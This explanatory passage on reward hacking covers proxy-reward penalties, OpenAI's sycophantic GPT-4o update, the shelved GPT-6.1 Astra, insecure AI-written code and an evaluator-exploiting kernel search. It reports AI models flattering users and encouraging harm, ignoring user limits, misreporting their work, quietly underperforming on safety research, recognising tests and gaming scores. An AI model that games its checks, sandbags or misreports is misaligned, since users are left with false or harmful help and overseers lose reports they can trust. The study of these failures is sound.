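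Nobody can calculate these shares directly in a large simulator, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimated the ratio from its output. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
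| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all three simulators. In the traffic and insulin simulators, policies trained with it achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the epidemic simulator, they achieved only about 11 per cent, so staying close to a mediocre reference policy can mean giving up most of the possible improvement.

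One variant, a KL penalty on situations alone, had a respectable median of −1.34 thousand in traffic but a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong.

These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers found by checking the true reward. A designer who could check the true reward would not need a proxy. The theoretical weight has the same problem, because calculating r also requires the true reward.

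### Training against the worst compatible reward

Because the true reward is unknown, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever one gives it the lowest score. This is a max-min problem, in which the policy maximises a score that an imagined opponent minimises by choosing the reward.

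They solve the opponent's part exactly. If p is the proxy gain in the same units as before, the worst possible true gain is

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

In the earlier example, with r at 0.8, p at 0.9 and χ² at 1, this guarantees a true gain of 0.46 instead of 0.375. The improvement comes from subtracting p², which accounts for the change in behaviour a policy needs to raise the proxy. The opponent can't use that part of the change to produce an error.

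The designer must supply the proxy, the reference policy and r before training. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r for each task and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case score, a method that doesn't require the true reward. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for insulin.

They also found that the earlier method trained its second network too little to estimate the ratios well, so the policies still visited some situations that the reference policy never reached. Training that network more reduced these visits and improved the worst-case score. However, accurate estimates can require a lot of data. The error bound that Liu and colleagues prove falls with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound can take 16 times as many samples.

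The max-min policies had better worst-case scores than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, partly because the max-min method trains for that score and the earlier method does not. The researchers describe their policies only as competitive on the true reward. In a more independent test, they drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations for traffic and the epidemic, without retraining the policies. The max-min policies had a higher average and a lower variance than the earlier method's over a wide range of correlations.

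A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or the number of infections. This keeps the opponent from choosing absurd rewards, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy could exploit. But the designer has to list the right features. In the epidemic task, the proxy omits political cost, which the true reward weights as heavily as infections. When Liu and colleagues tested both versions on features missing from the list, the second version's performance fell, while the general version's hardly changed. They did not use the second version for insulin, where choosing suitable health measures would have required medical knowledge. They warn that an arbitrary choice might have little or no correlation with the true objective.

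### Repairing the proxy with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy reward and learn a correction to add to it, instead of constraining the policy. They expect this to take less human feedback than learning a whole reward from scratch, because the proxy may be wrong about only a few events, such as stopping on the ramp.

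In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and records runs of that policy and of a reference policy. A person says which run in each pair is better, and the algorithm adjusts the correction to the reward to fit those answers. It then trains on the corrected reward in the next round.

If the person prefers a run in which the car merges, the algorithm could raise the reward for merging or lower the reward for stopping. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues bias it towards lowering the reward for stopping, because they think most harmful proxies reward bad behaviour too much. They also discourage any correction where the proxy already ranks the runs correctly. Both biases weaken over the rounds, in case the assumption about the proxy is wrong.

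This method needs no value for r. The reference policy can be poor because it serves as a contrast, and the new policy doesn't have to stay near it. On the benchmark tasks from Pan and colleagues, the method matched or outperformed every alternative the researchers tried and needed substantially fewer preferences to learn good policies. They also prove that, for simple problems with a finite number of situations, a variant of the method has a total shortfall during learning that is at most a constant factor larger than that of an earlier preference-based method.

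In these experiments, a formula supplied the preferences instead of people. It usually chooses the run with the higher total reward, and does so more often when the difference is larger. It chooses a run that is 2 points better about 88 per cent of the time. Real people would have to notice the harm themselves. A car stuck on a ramp is obvious in a recording, but someone comparing two epidemics by their infection and hospital figures could easily miss the political damage. Obtaining the recordings also requires running the exploiting policy, which is harmless in a simulator but could injure a real patient.

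## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a formula instead of people to compare runs by their true reward. People who rate a chatbot's answers can't compare them that way, and they sometimes prefer an answer because it flatters them. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model agreed with users far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

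The update had passed OpenAI's tests, including a trial with real users, but no test in the release process measured excessive agreement. OpenAI explained the episode in a short account in April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### Training a chat model on human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on good answers that people or other models have written. To improve it further by reinforcement learning, they need a score for its answers. They usually show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. In the standard form,

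probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, including their mistakes. If people can't check a medical claim and choose the more reassuring answer, the reward model learns to score reassurance higher. With enough optimisation, the chat model can exploit such errors.

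OpenAI combines several reward signals. Its May account lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek a person's approval at the expense of a good answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it to include answers that exploit the quirks of human evaluators to look better without being better. By that definition, sycophancy is a form of reward hacking whenever the evaluators' approval is the reward.

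According to OpenAI, the April model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report of a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied slogans celebrating hunger.

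### The changes and the tests

OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI often tests many small changes to the training process separately, combines them in one model, and evaluates that model for release. The April update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, more recent data, and memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations.

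One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up records only that a person liked an answer when they read it. A user may give a thumbs-up to extravagant praise of their business plan, and that rating will not change if the business fails a year later. In its April account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

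OpenAI then checked the combined model in several ways. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing the results with those for the current model. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The ratings were now also part of the training reward, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way. The other two measures were more independent, but a flattering model could do well on both.

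The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, but sycophancy can harm someone asking for advice in good faith. OpenAI also tested answers on suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

Finally, experienced staff talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

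OpenAI therefore did not measure sycophancy in its release process, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not turned that research into release tests.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the subjective doubts of a few experts. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The doubts may have seemed less decisive at the time than they do in hindsight. OpenAI did not report how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't judge how strong a warning this was.

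The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

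ChatGPT's users, about 500 million a week at the time according to OpenAI, exposed the problem through ordinary use. The test group's approval and the later complaints can both be genuine, because an average rating can rise when many people enjoy slightly warmer answers, even if a much smaller number receive dangerous encouragement. The A/B test did not measure sycophancy in enough detail to distinguish these effects.

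OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

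### What OpenAI knows about the cause

The account of the events comes from OpenAI itself, but it is specific and includes facts that embarrass the company. OpenAI explains the cause more tentatively.

| Change in the update | What OpenAI wrote about its effect |
|---|---|
| Reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Likely amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers |
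| Better use of memory | Can worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, with no evidence of a broad increase |
| More recent data | No specific effect given |
| All the changes together | Believed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check |

In its April account, OpenAI stated that too much focus on short-term feedback had made the model overly supportive. In the longer account a few days later, it called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Quoting only the April account makes the cause sound more certain than OpenAI later considered it.

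OpenAI's accounts also leave unclear how new the thumbs signal was. In April, the company described such feedback as a normal part of training its models, but in May it described a signal based on thumbs data as an addition in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but it didn't explain the difference in either account.

Changes that are harmless separately could cause sycophancy together. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one under the old reward, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

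| Changes included | Lead of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Any one | 0.6 |
| Any two | 0.2 |
| All three | −0.2 |

An engineer who tests each of the three changes separately finds that the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one. When all three are present, the flattering answer outscores it, and further training makes the flattering answer more likely.

The usual way to find a cause is an ablation, in which researchers retrain the model without one of the changes and compare the results. OpenAI reported no ablation in either account. In the invented example, even an ablation would give confusing results, because removing any one of the changes restores the honest answer's lead, so each change would look like the cause. Researchers would also need to train a model with each change alone to see that no single change was enough.

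The thumbs signal alone might also have been enough to cause the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but the individual tests may have missed sycophancy just as the release tests did.

### Was it reward-chasing?

OpenAI added users' approval to the reward, and users sometimes approve of agreement more than accuracy. The resulting model pleased the people in the A/B test but behaved in a way the Model Spec discouraged. OpenAI had therefore written down the relevant part of its true objective before the update.

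If OpenAI's explanation is right, the main reward signal had indirectly discouraged sycophancy, and the combined changes reduced that signal's influence. In that case, the signal worked like a penalty, which other rewards could outweigh, rather than a constraint. The update is therefore closer to the traffic example, where the rewards had the wrong weights, than to the uncleaned kitchen, which was a simple omission.

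OpenAI published no reward scores for the old and new versions, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the sycophantic answers earned more reward. Changes in data or memory could also have affected the model's behaviour without any reward for flattery. For example, a model can imitate agreeable answers in its training data or repeat opinions saved in memory from earlier conversations.

The system prompt change does not establish what caused the shift either, because instructions can reduce a behaviour whatever its cause. OpenAI also did not publish a measurement of how well the instructions worked. Reward-chasing is the most plausible explanation for at least part of the shift, but the published evidence does not show how much.

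### Measurements of sycophancy since then

OpenAI's two accounts contain no sycophancy score for the April update or the version it replaced. The evidence that the update was worse is OpenAI's own judgement, users' complaints and published examples. These establish that there was a problem, but not how much more often the new version agreed with a false or harmful claim.

*ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends summary of Wall Street Journal reporting on later models, cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Because this figure is relative, it does not show how common the behaviour was before or is now.

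Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These independent findings are consistent with OpenAI's claim. They cover some of the most serious effects of sycophancy, but a model could improve on those and still overpraise a mediocre essay.

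Concern about GPT-4o continued after OpenAI restored the earlier version. The same report linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting, and noted that other AI models were implicated in some cases. Digital Trends cautions that these associations do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths. They are also not evidence about the April update in particular, which was in use for only a few days, but they do suggest that a rollback should not count as proof that the older version was safe.

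A journalist's experiment shows one way to look for sycophancy and why it is hard to measure. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, the writer told a later version of ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and asked whether it agreed. It partly agreed. In a new conversation, the writer claimed that social media had made people lonelier, and the answer began "Broadly, yes".

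The shift might be sycophancy, but the second claim might also have better evidence. A more careful test would include a neutral version of the question, repeat each version many times, and measure how far the answers move towards the user's stated opinion. The writer ran only five small tests and acknowledged that the method was inexact.

### A candidate that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, that October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was designed to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

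According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used external tools when this could be unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

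Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In 2025, OpenAI had chosen to release the GPT-4o update. Both candidates looked better on something the company wanted, but in 2026 it tested the property that had declined and treated a poor result as a reason not to release.

OpenAI's documents show a change in what it tested. In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, has separate sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

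The GPT-4o episode may have contributed to these changes, but was not the only reason for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the company's stronger alignment requirements to July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It also says that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### The unknown cause of the decline

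Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and getting it to push through obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Some obstacles are technical problems that a good agent should try to solve, such as a program that crashes. Others are limits set by the user. If a reward counts only completed tasks, the model gets the same reward for overcoming either kind of obstacle, and training will encourage it to overcome both.

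That would be a clear case of reward-chasing, but it is a hypothesis, because the reports do not describe the training reward or identify which change caused the decline. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the root cause, keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. This plan suggests that OpenAI expected further training to help, but it does not show that earlier reinforcement learning caused the fault.

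Some press coverage discusses the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra alongside a 20 September incident in which an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI attributed the incident to a different model, so the incident does little to explain why GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests.

OpenAI came closer to identifying a faulty reward in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Inc. Russia reports that the model sometimes quietly did less work on AI safety research instead of openly refusing. It completed 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist in safety research scenarios, compared with 16 per cent in scenarios about general capabilities. OpenAI found that a grader, the program that scores answers, gave hidden refusals higher scores than open ones. Its engineers thought training might have accidentally rewarded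 the behaviour, and they found no evidence that the model was deliberately sabotaging the research. The grader's scoring is more direct evidence of a faulty reward than a trade-off between two test results, although a full demonstration would still require retraining the model with the grader corrected.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also more capable than the last released model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the successor scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

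OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes its overview, where OpenAI reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Incomplete reporting was also one of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. Because the overview compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved.

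In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result of the models assessed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the model exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8 per cent of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test measured how often models obtained high scores without completing the task. It did not measure sycophancy, and a model could do well on it while giving users incomplete reports.

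GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass an alignment evaluation and still behave worse in ordinary use. thezvi argues that similar scores are not reassuring, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. Scores alone cannot show whether a model behaves well everywhere or only when it recognises a test.

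## Generated code that passes its tests

A program can pass every test and still let an attacker read private files, or be so badly written that no project would accept it. Developers can check a program's results by running it. This is cheaper than asking people to judge answers, as OpenAI had to do for ChatGPT, and flattery can't affect the result.

### Tests as a reward

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A common reward is the share of tests the code passes, so a program that passes nine out of ten earns 0.9. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares this reward with four others. Those four are based on whether the model's answer contains any code, whether the code follows the language's grammar, how closely it resembles a known solution, and what faults a static analyser finds by examining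 the code without running it. Only the test-based reward directly measures whether the code works.

Suppose a website needs a function that opens a user's file by name. Ten tests cover files that exist, and an eleventh covers one that doesn't. A simple version opens whatever path it receives and passes all eleven. A user who types "../bob/tax.pdf" can read Bob's tax return, because the two dots lead out of the user's folder. A safer version first checks that the file is inside that folder. It also passes all eleven tests, so both versions earn the same reward.

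The safer version contains more code, so there are more chances for a mistake that fails a test. It may score slightly lower on average, much as the robot that cleaned the whole house lost points for the electricity it used.

Security requires that nobody be able to do what the code should prevent, and attackers can try inputs the developers never listed. More tests of what legitimate users do would therefore not help. Maintainability, or how easily other programmers can understand and change the code, is even harder to test because it need not affect the output.

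### Code that works and code that is secure

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored function and security separately. Vibe coding means asking an AI agent for software in ordinary language and barely reviewing the code it writes. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks based on security fixes in open-source Python projects.

For each task, the researchers started with the version of the project just before the security fix. One AI agent deleted the flawed feature, and another wrote a request for it that did not mention security. The project's existing functional tests check whether a new version of the feature works, and the security tests that came with the fix check whether it is secure. The researchers kept a task only if the original, flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. Every task therefore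 has at least one insecure solution that passes the functional tests.

They tested four models in three agent frameworks, which let a model read files, run commands and revise its work. The first three columns below are for SWE-agent, one of the frameworks. The last column averages results over all three frameworks and includes only tasks that all four models solved.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions | Secure share on tasks all models solved |
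|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% | 21.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 25% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 35% | 30.4% |

Anyone choosing by functional tests would pick Claude 4 Sonnet, but it wrote the least secure code on the tasks that all four models solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved the fewest tasks, wrote the most secure code on that shared set. It solved only 34 tasks with SWE-agent, so the comparison covers at most that many, and a few different results could change the order.

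One of Claude 4 Sonnet's insecure solutions was a password-checking function for Django, a widely used web framework. When an account has no usable password, the secure version does a fake check so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answer, so it passed the functional tests, but an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

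Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had first written insecurely, so the original programmers would have scored zero. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often generated code is insecure in general. *BaxBench* (2025) combined 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks for the server side of web applications to create 392 tasks. It tested 11 models, and even the leading ones rarely produced code that was both correct and secure, so the choice of tasks in SusVibes can't explain the whole gap.

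The problem also appears in software that people use. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined 1,186 vulnerabilities in publicly deployed applications and found at least one in 91 per cent of the applications. About two-thirds were rated critical or high severity. These figures alone don't show whether human programmers would have done better.

### Is training on tests the cause?

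Training that rewards only passing tests could produce this gap, but so could imitation. Models learn from code people wrote, and SusVibes consists of mistakes people made, so a model could repeat those mistakes without being rewarded for them.

The agent may also write insecure code because it does only what the user asks. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. Their standard instructions already included a general reminder about security. When the instructions also named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the number of working, secure solutions rose from 22 to 28 out of 186. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, working, secure solutions rose from 22 to 27, but the total number of working solutions fell from 106 to 93. An incomplete request therefore seems to explain only a small part of the problem.

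*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* traces the vulnerabilities to security requirements that agents forgot, never recognised, or ranked below immediate functionality. Agents often recognised a risk and still delivered insecure code. Rewarding a model only for working code could teach it to do this, but this observation is not enough to establish the cause.

Zhao and colleagues also compared two generations of Google's model. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its share of secure solutions on common tasks was only 1.3 times as high. In the other two frameworks, that share was lower than the older model's. They conclude that current training for reasoning improves function much more than security. That is plausible, but two commercial models can differ in many ways besides their reward.

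Comparisons of finished models show a gap between passing functional tests and writing secure code, but they don't establish its cause. To investigate the cause, researchers could measure the security of one model's code, train the model by reinforcement learning on functional tests alone, and then measure the security of its code again.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

A human has to judge whether code is maintainable. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, asked maintainers to review patches (code changes) that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark uses automated tests to decide whether a patch resolves one of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Maintainers decide which patches a project accepts, or merges.

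Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing which were which. The AI patches came from five models that had each attempted the same 95 issues. Of those 475 attempts, 265 (56 per cent) passed the automated tests. The share that maintainers would merge was about 21 per cent, 35 percentage points lower.

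Some of that difference reflects the maintainers' standards, because they would have merged only 68 per cent of the human patches. METR therefore divided the maintainers' figures by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24 points. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in that 68 per cent. The figure comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent. The gap would then be about 18 to 30 points, so it would not disappear.

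The maintainers rejected some patches for poor quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking a different part of the program or not properly fixing the issue, so the tests had missed functional faults as well as poor quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. These scores are almost equal, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models.

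METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

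The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not hold for later models. METR found some evidence that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results. But among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so there may be no difference.

An earlier comparison by METR covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Its human patches averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample, so the two sets of results do not show a trend.

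### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, for Nvidia's CUDA platform. A faster kernel saves money and electricity, and speed is easy to measure, so the task seems ideal for automatic search.

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used the KernelBench benchmark in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. Each of its 250 tasks is an operation written in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. A kernel has to produce the same output as PyTorch, within a small tolerance. Its speed-up is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

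The system first has a language model write one correct kernel. It then gives that kernel to several models, prompts them for faster versions, and tests each version, recording whether it is correct and how long it takes to run. In later rounds, it gives the models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and prompts them to improve on these.

The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. Lange and colleagues reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations. Halfacree reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) that Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations.

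Outside analysts could not verify these figures. Within days, Sakana AI said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised, repaired the evaluation and promised to revise the paper.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel that does no work can pass the correctness check. If the evaluation runs PyTorch first, the correct answer can remain in the processor's memory, and the kernel may receive the same region of memory for its output. The evaluation then reads the old answer, marks it correct and records a very short running time. A kernel that does nothing will be the fastest of those that pass, so a search for speed favours it.

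According to Halfacree, Sakana AI had already discarded some early results because kernels had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. The company fixed the flaws it knew about, but the search still found others.

### Selection without training

Sakana AI's search selected among kernels written by existing language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training any of them. Even if no model has learned to exploit the test, it is enough for one to occasionally write a kernel that does, because the search will keep that kernel for its speed and show it to the models as an example. If one candidate in 200 exploits a flaw, the chance of getting at least one such kernel is about 5 per cent with ten candidates and about 99 per cent with a thousand.

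In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks. It scored much higher than Kevin-32B, a model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. Lange and colleagues then found that their speed-ups came largely from flaws in the tasks. Excluding the flawed tasks reduced the average speed-up from 3.13 to 1.49.

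They excluded 88 of the 200 tasks, mostly because a language model judged the PyTorch version inefficient. One of these tasks multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch version carries out the full multiplication, which takes a billion multiplications for two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. Scaling each row by its diagonal entry gives the same result with only a million. The kernel scaled the rows and did run 51 times faster, but mainly because the PyTorch version was so inefficient.

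Another task includes a softmax step, which divides the exponential of each number in a list by the sum of all the exponentials. Here the list has only one number, so the result is always 1. The kernel used the constant 1 and ran about 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its code still contains the long calculation that should precede the softmax but never uses the result, so someone skimming the code could easily miss the shortcut.

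### Stricter tests for kernels

Lange and colleagues built a stricter test suite, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel from several starting states and with several input settings, measures running time in more than one way, and includes static analysis. On these tasks, the best speed-up was about 2.5 times, which is still useful but far below the original claims.

Testing on varied inputs catches a kernel that has stored the answer to one test, but it would not have caught the softmax shortcut, because the correct output of that task is the same for every input. Lange and colleagues therefore also filtered out tasks whose output hardly changed when the inputs did.

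The stricter suite tested correctness in several settings, but the search optimised speed for only one input size. On other sizes, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while those for a more complex part of a neural network kept theirs. A developer who needs speed on many input sizes has to include those sizes in the speed score or check the kernel's speed on them before adopting it.

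Other researchers no longer rely on the "correct" label on Sakana AI's kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel labeled correct. If it exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, until they accepted one or ran out.

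This is a sensible precaution, but the order biases the review towards accepting any exploits it misses, because the kernels with the largest false speed-ups come first.

### Hidden tests and random inputs

Developers can also hide some tests from the search so that it can't fit the code to them. Hidden tests catch a program that has memorised the visible examples, but a hidden test that requests an ordinary file would miss the unsafe file function, just as a visible test would.

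A hidden test can also reject good code. OpenAI found that tests taken from real code changes can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one change instead of every valid solution. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues reviewed all their security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended on how the original fix worked. In METR's sample, the maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues, but that sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

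Random inputs reach cases that nobody listed, but they rarely resemble an attack. If a test generator picks each character of a file name at random from 95 possibilities, only about one name in 857,000 begins with "../". A security tester who knows this attack would try that prefix immediately. In the Django function, no input would reveal the leak if the test compared only the answers, because the leak was in the response time.

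### Putting security in the reward

Adding a security score to the reward penalises vulnerabilities during training, provided that the score detects them. Static analysis is an easy way to produce this score because it needs neither attacks nor a running program. But a clean scan is of little value if the code does nothing useful. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot, combined a reward for passing tests with a penalty for static-analysis findings. The analyser flagged none of the programs, but only 5 per cent of them passed even one test. The tasks were programming-competition problems, which probably gave the analyser little to find.

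Researchers therefore measure security and function together. SusVibes counts a solution as secure only if it also works. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) reports the share of code that is secure, the share that passes functional tests, and a joint score. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) gives secure code less credit if it fails functional tests. One of the paper's two security benchmarks has no functional tests, so a language model judges whether the code works, and its score may also be wrong.

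*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) tested whether training on a security score improves security more generally. It compared six rewards that used the same functional tests and differed only in how they scored security. The researchers trained models on 655 tasks and graded them on 164 others, using functional and security tests that were not part of any reward.

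When the training reward came from a static analyser or a learned security scorer alone, little of the improvement carried over to the hidden tests. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the hidden-test score eventually fell while the training reward kept rising. The hidden tests exposed the problem but could not prevent it because they had no influence on training.

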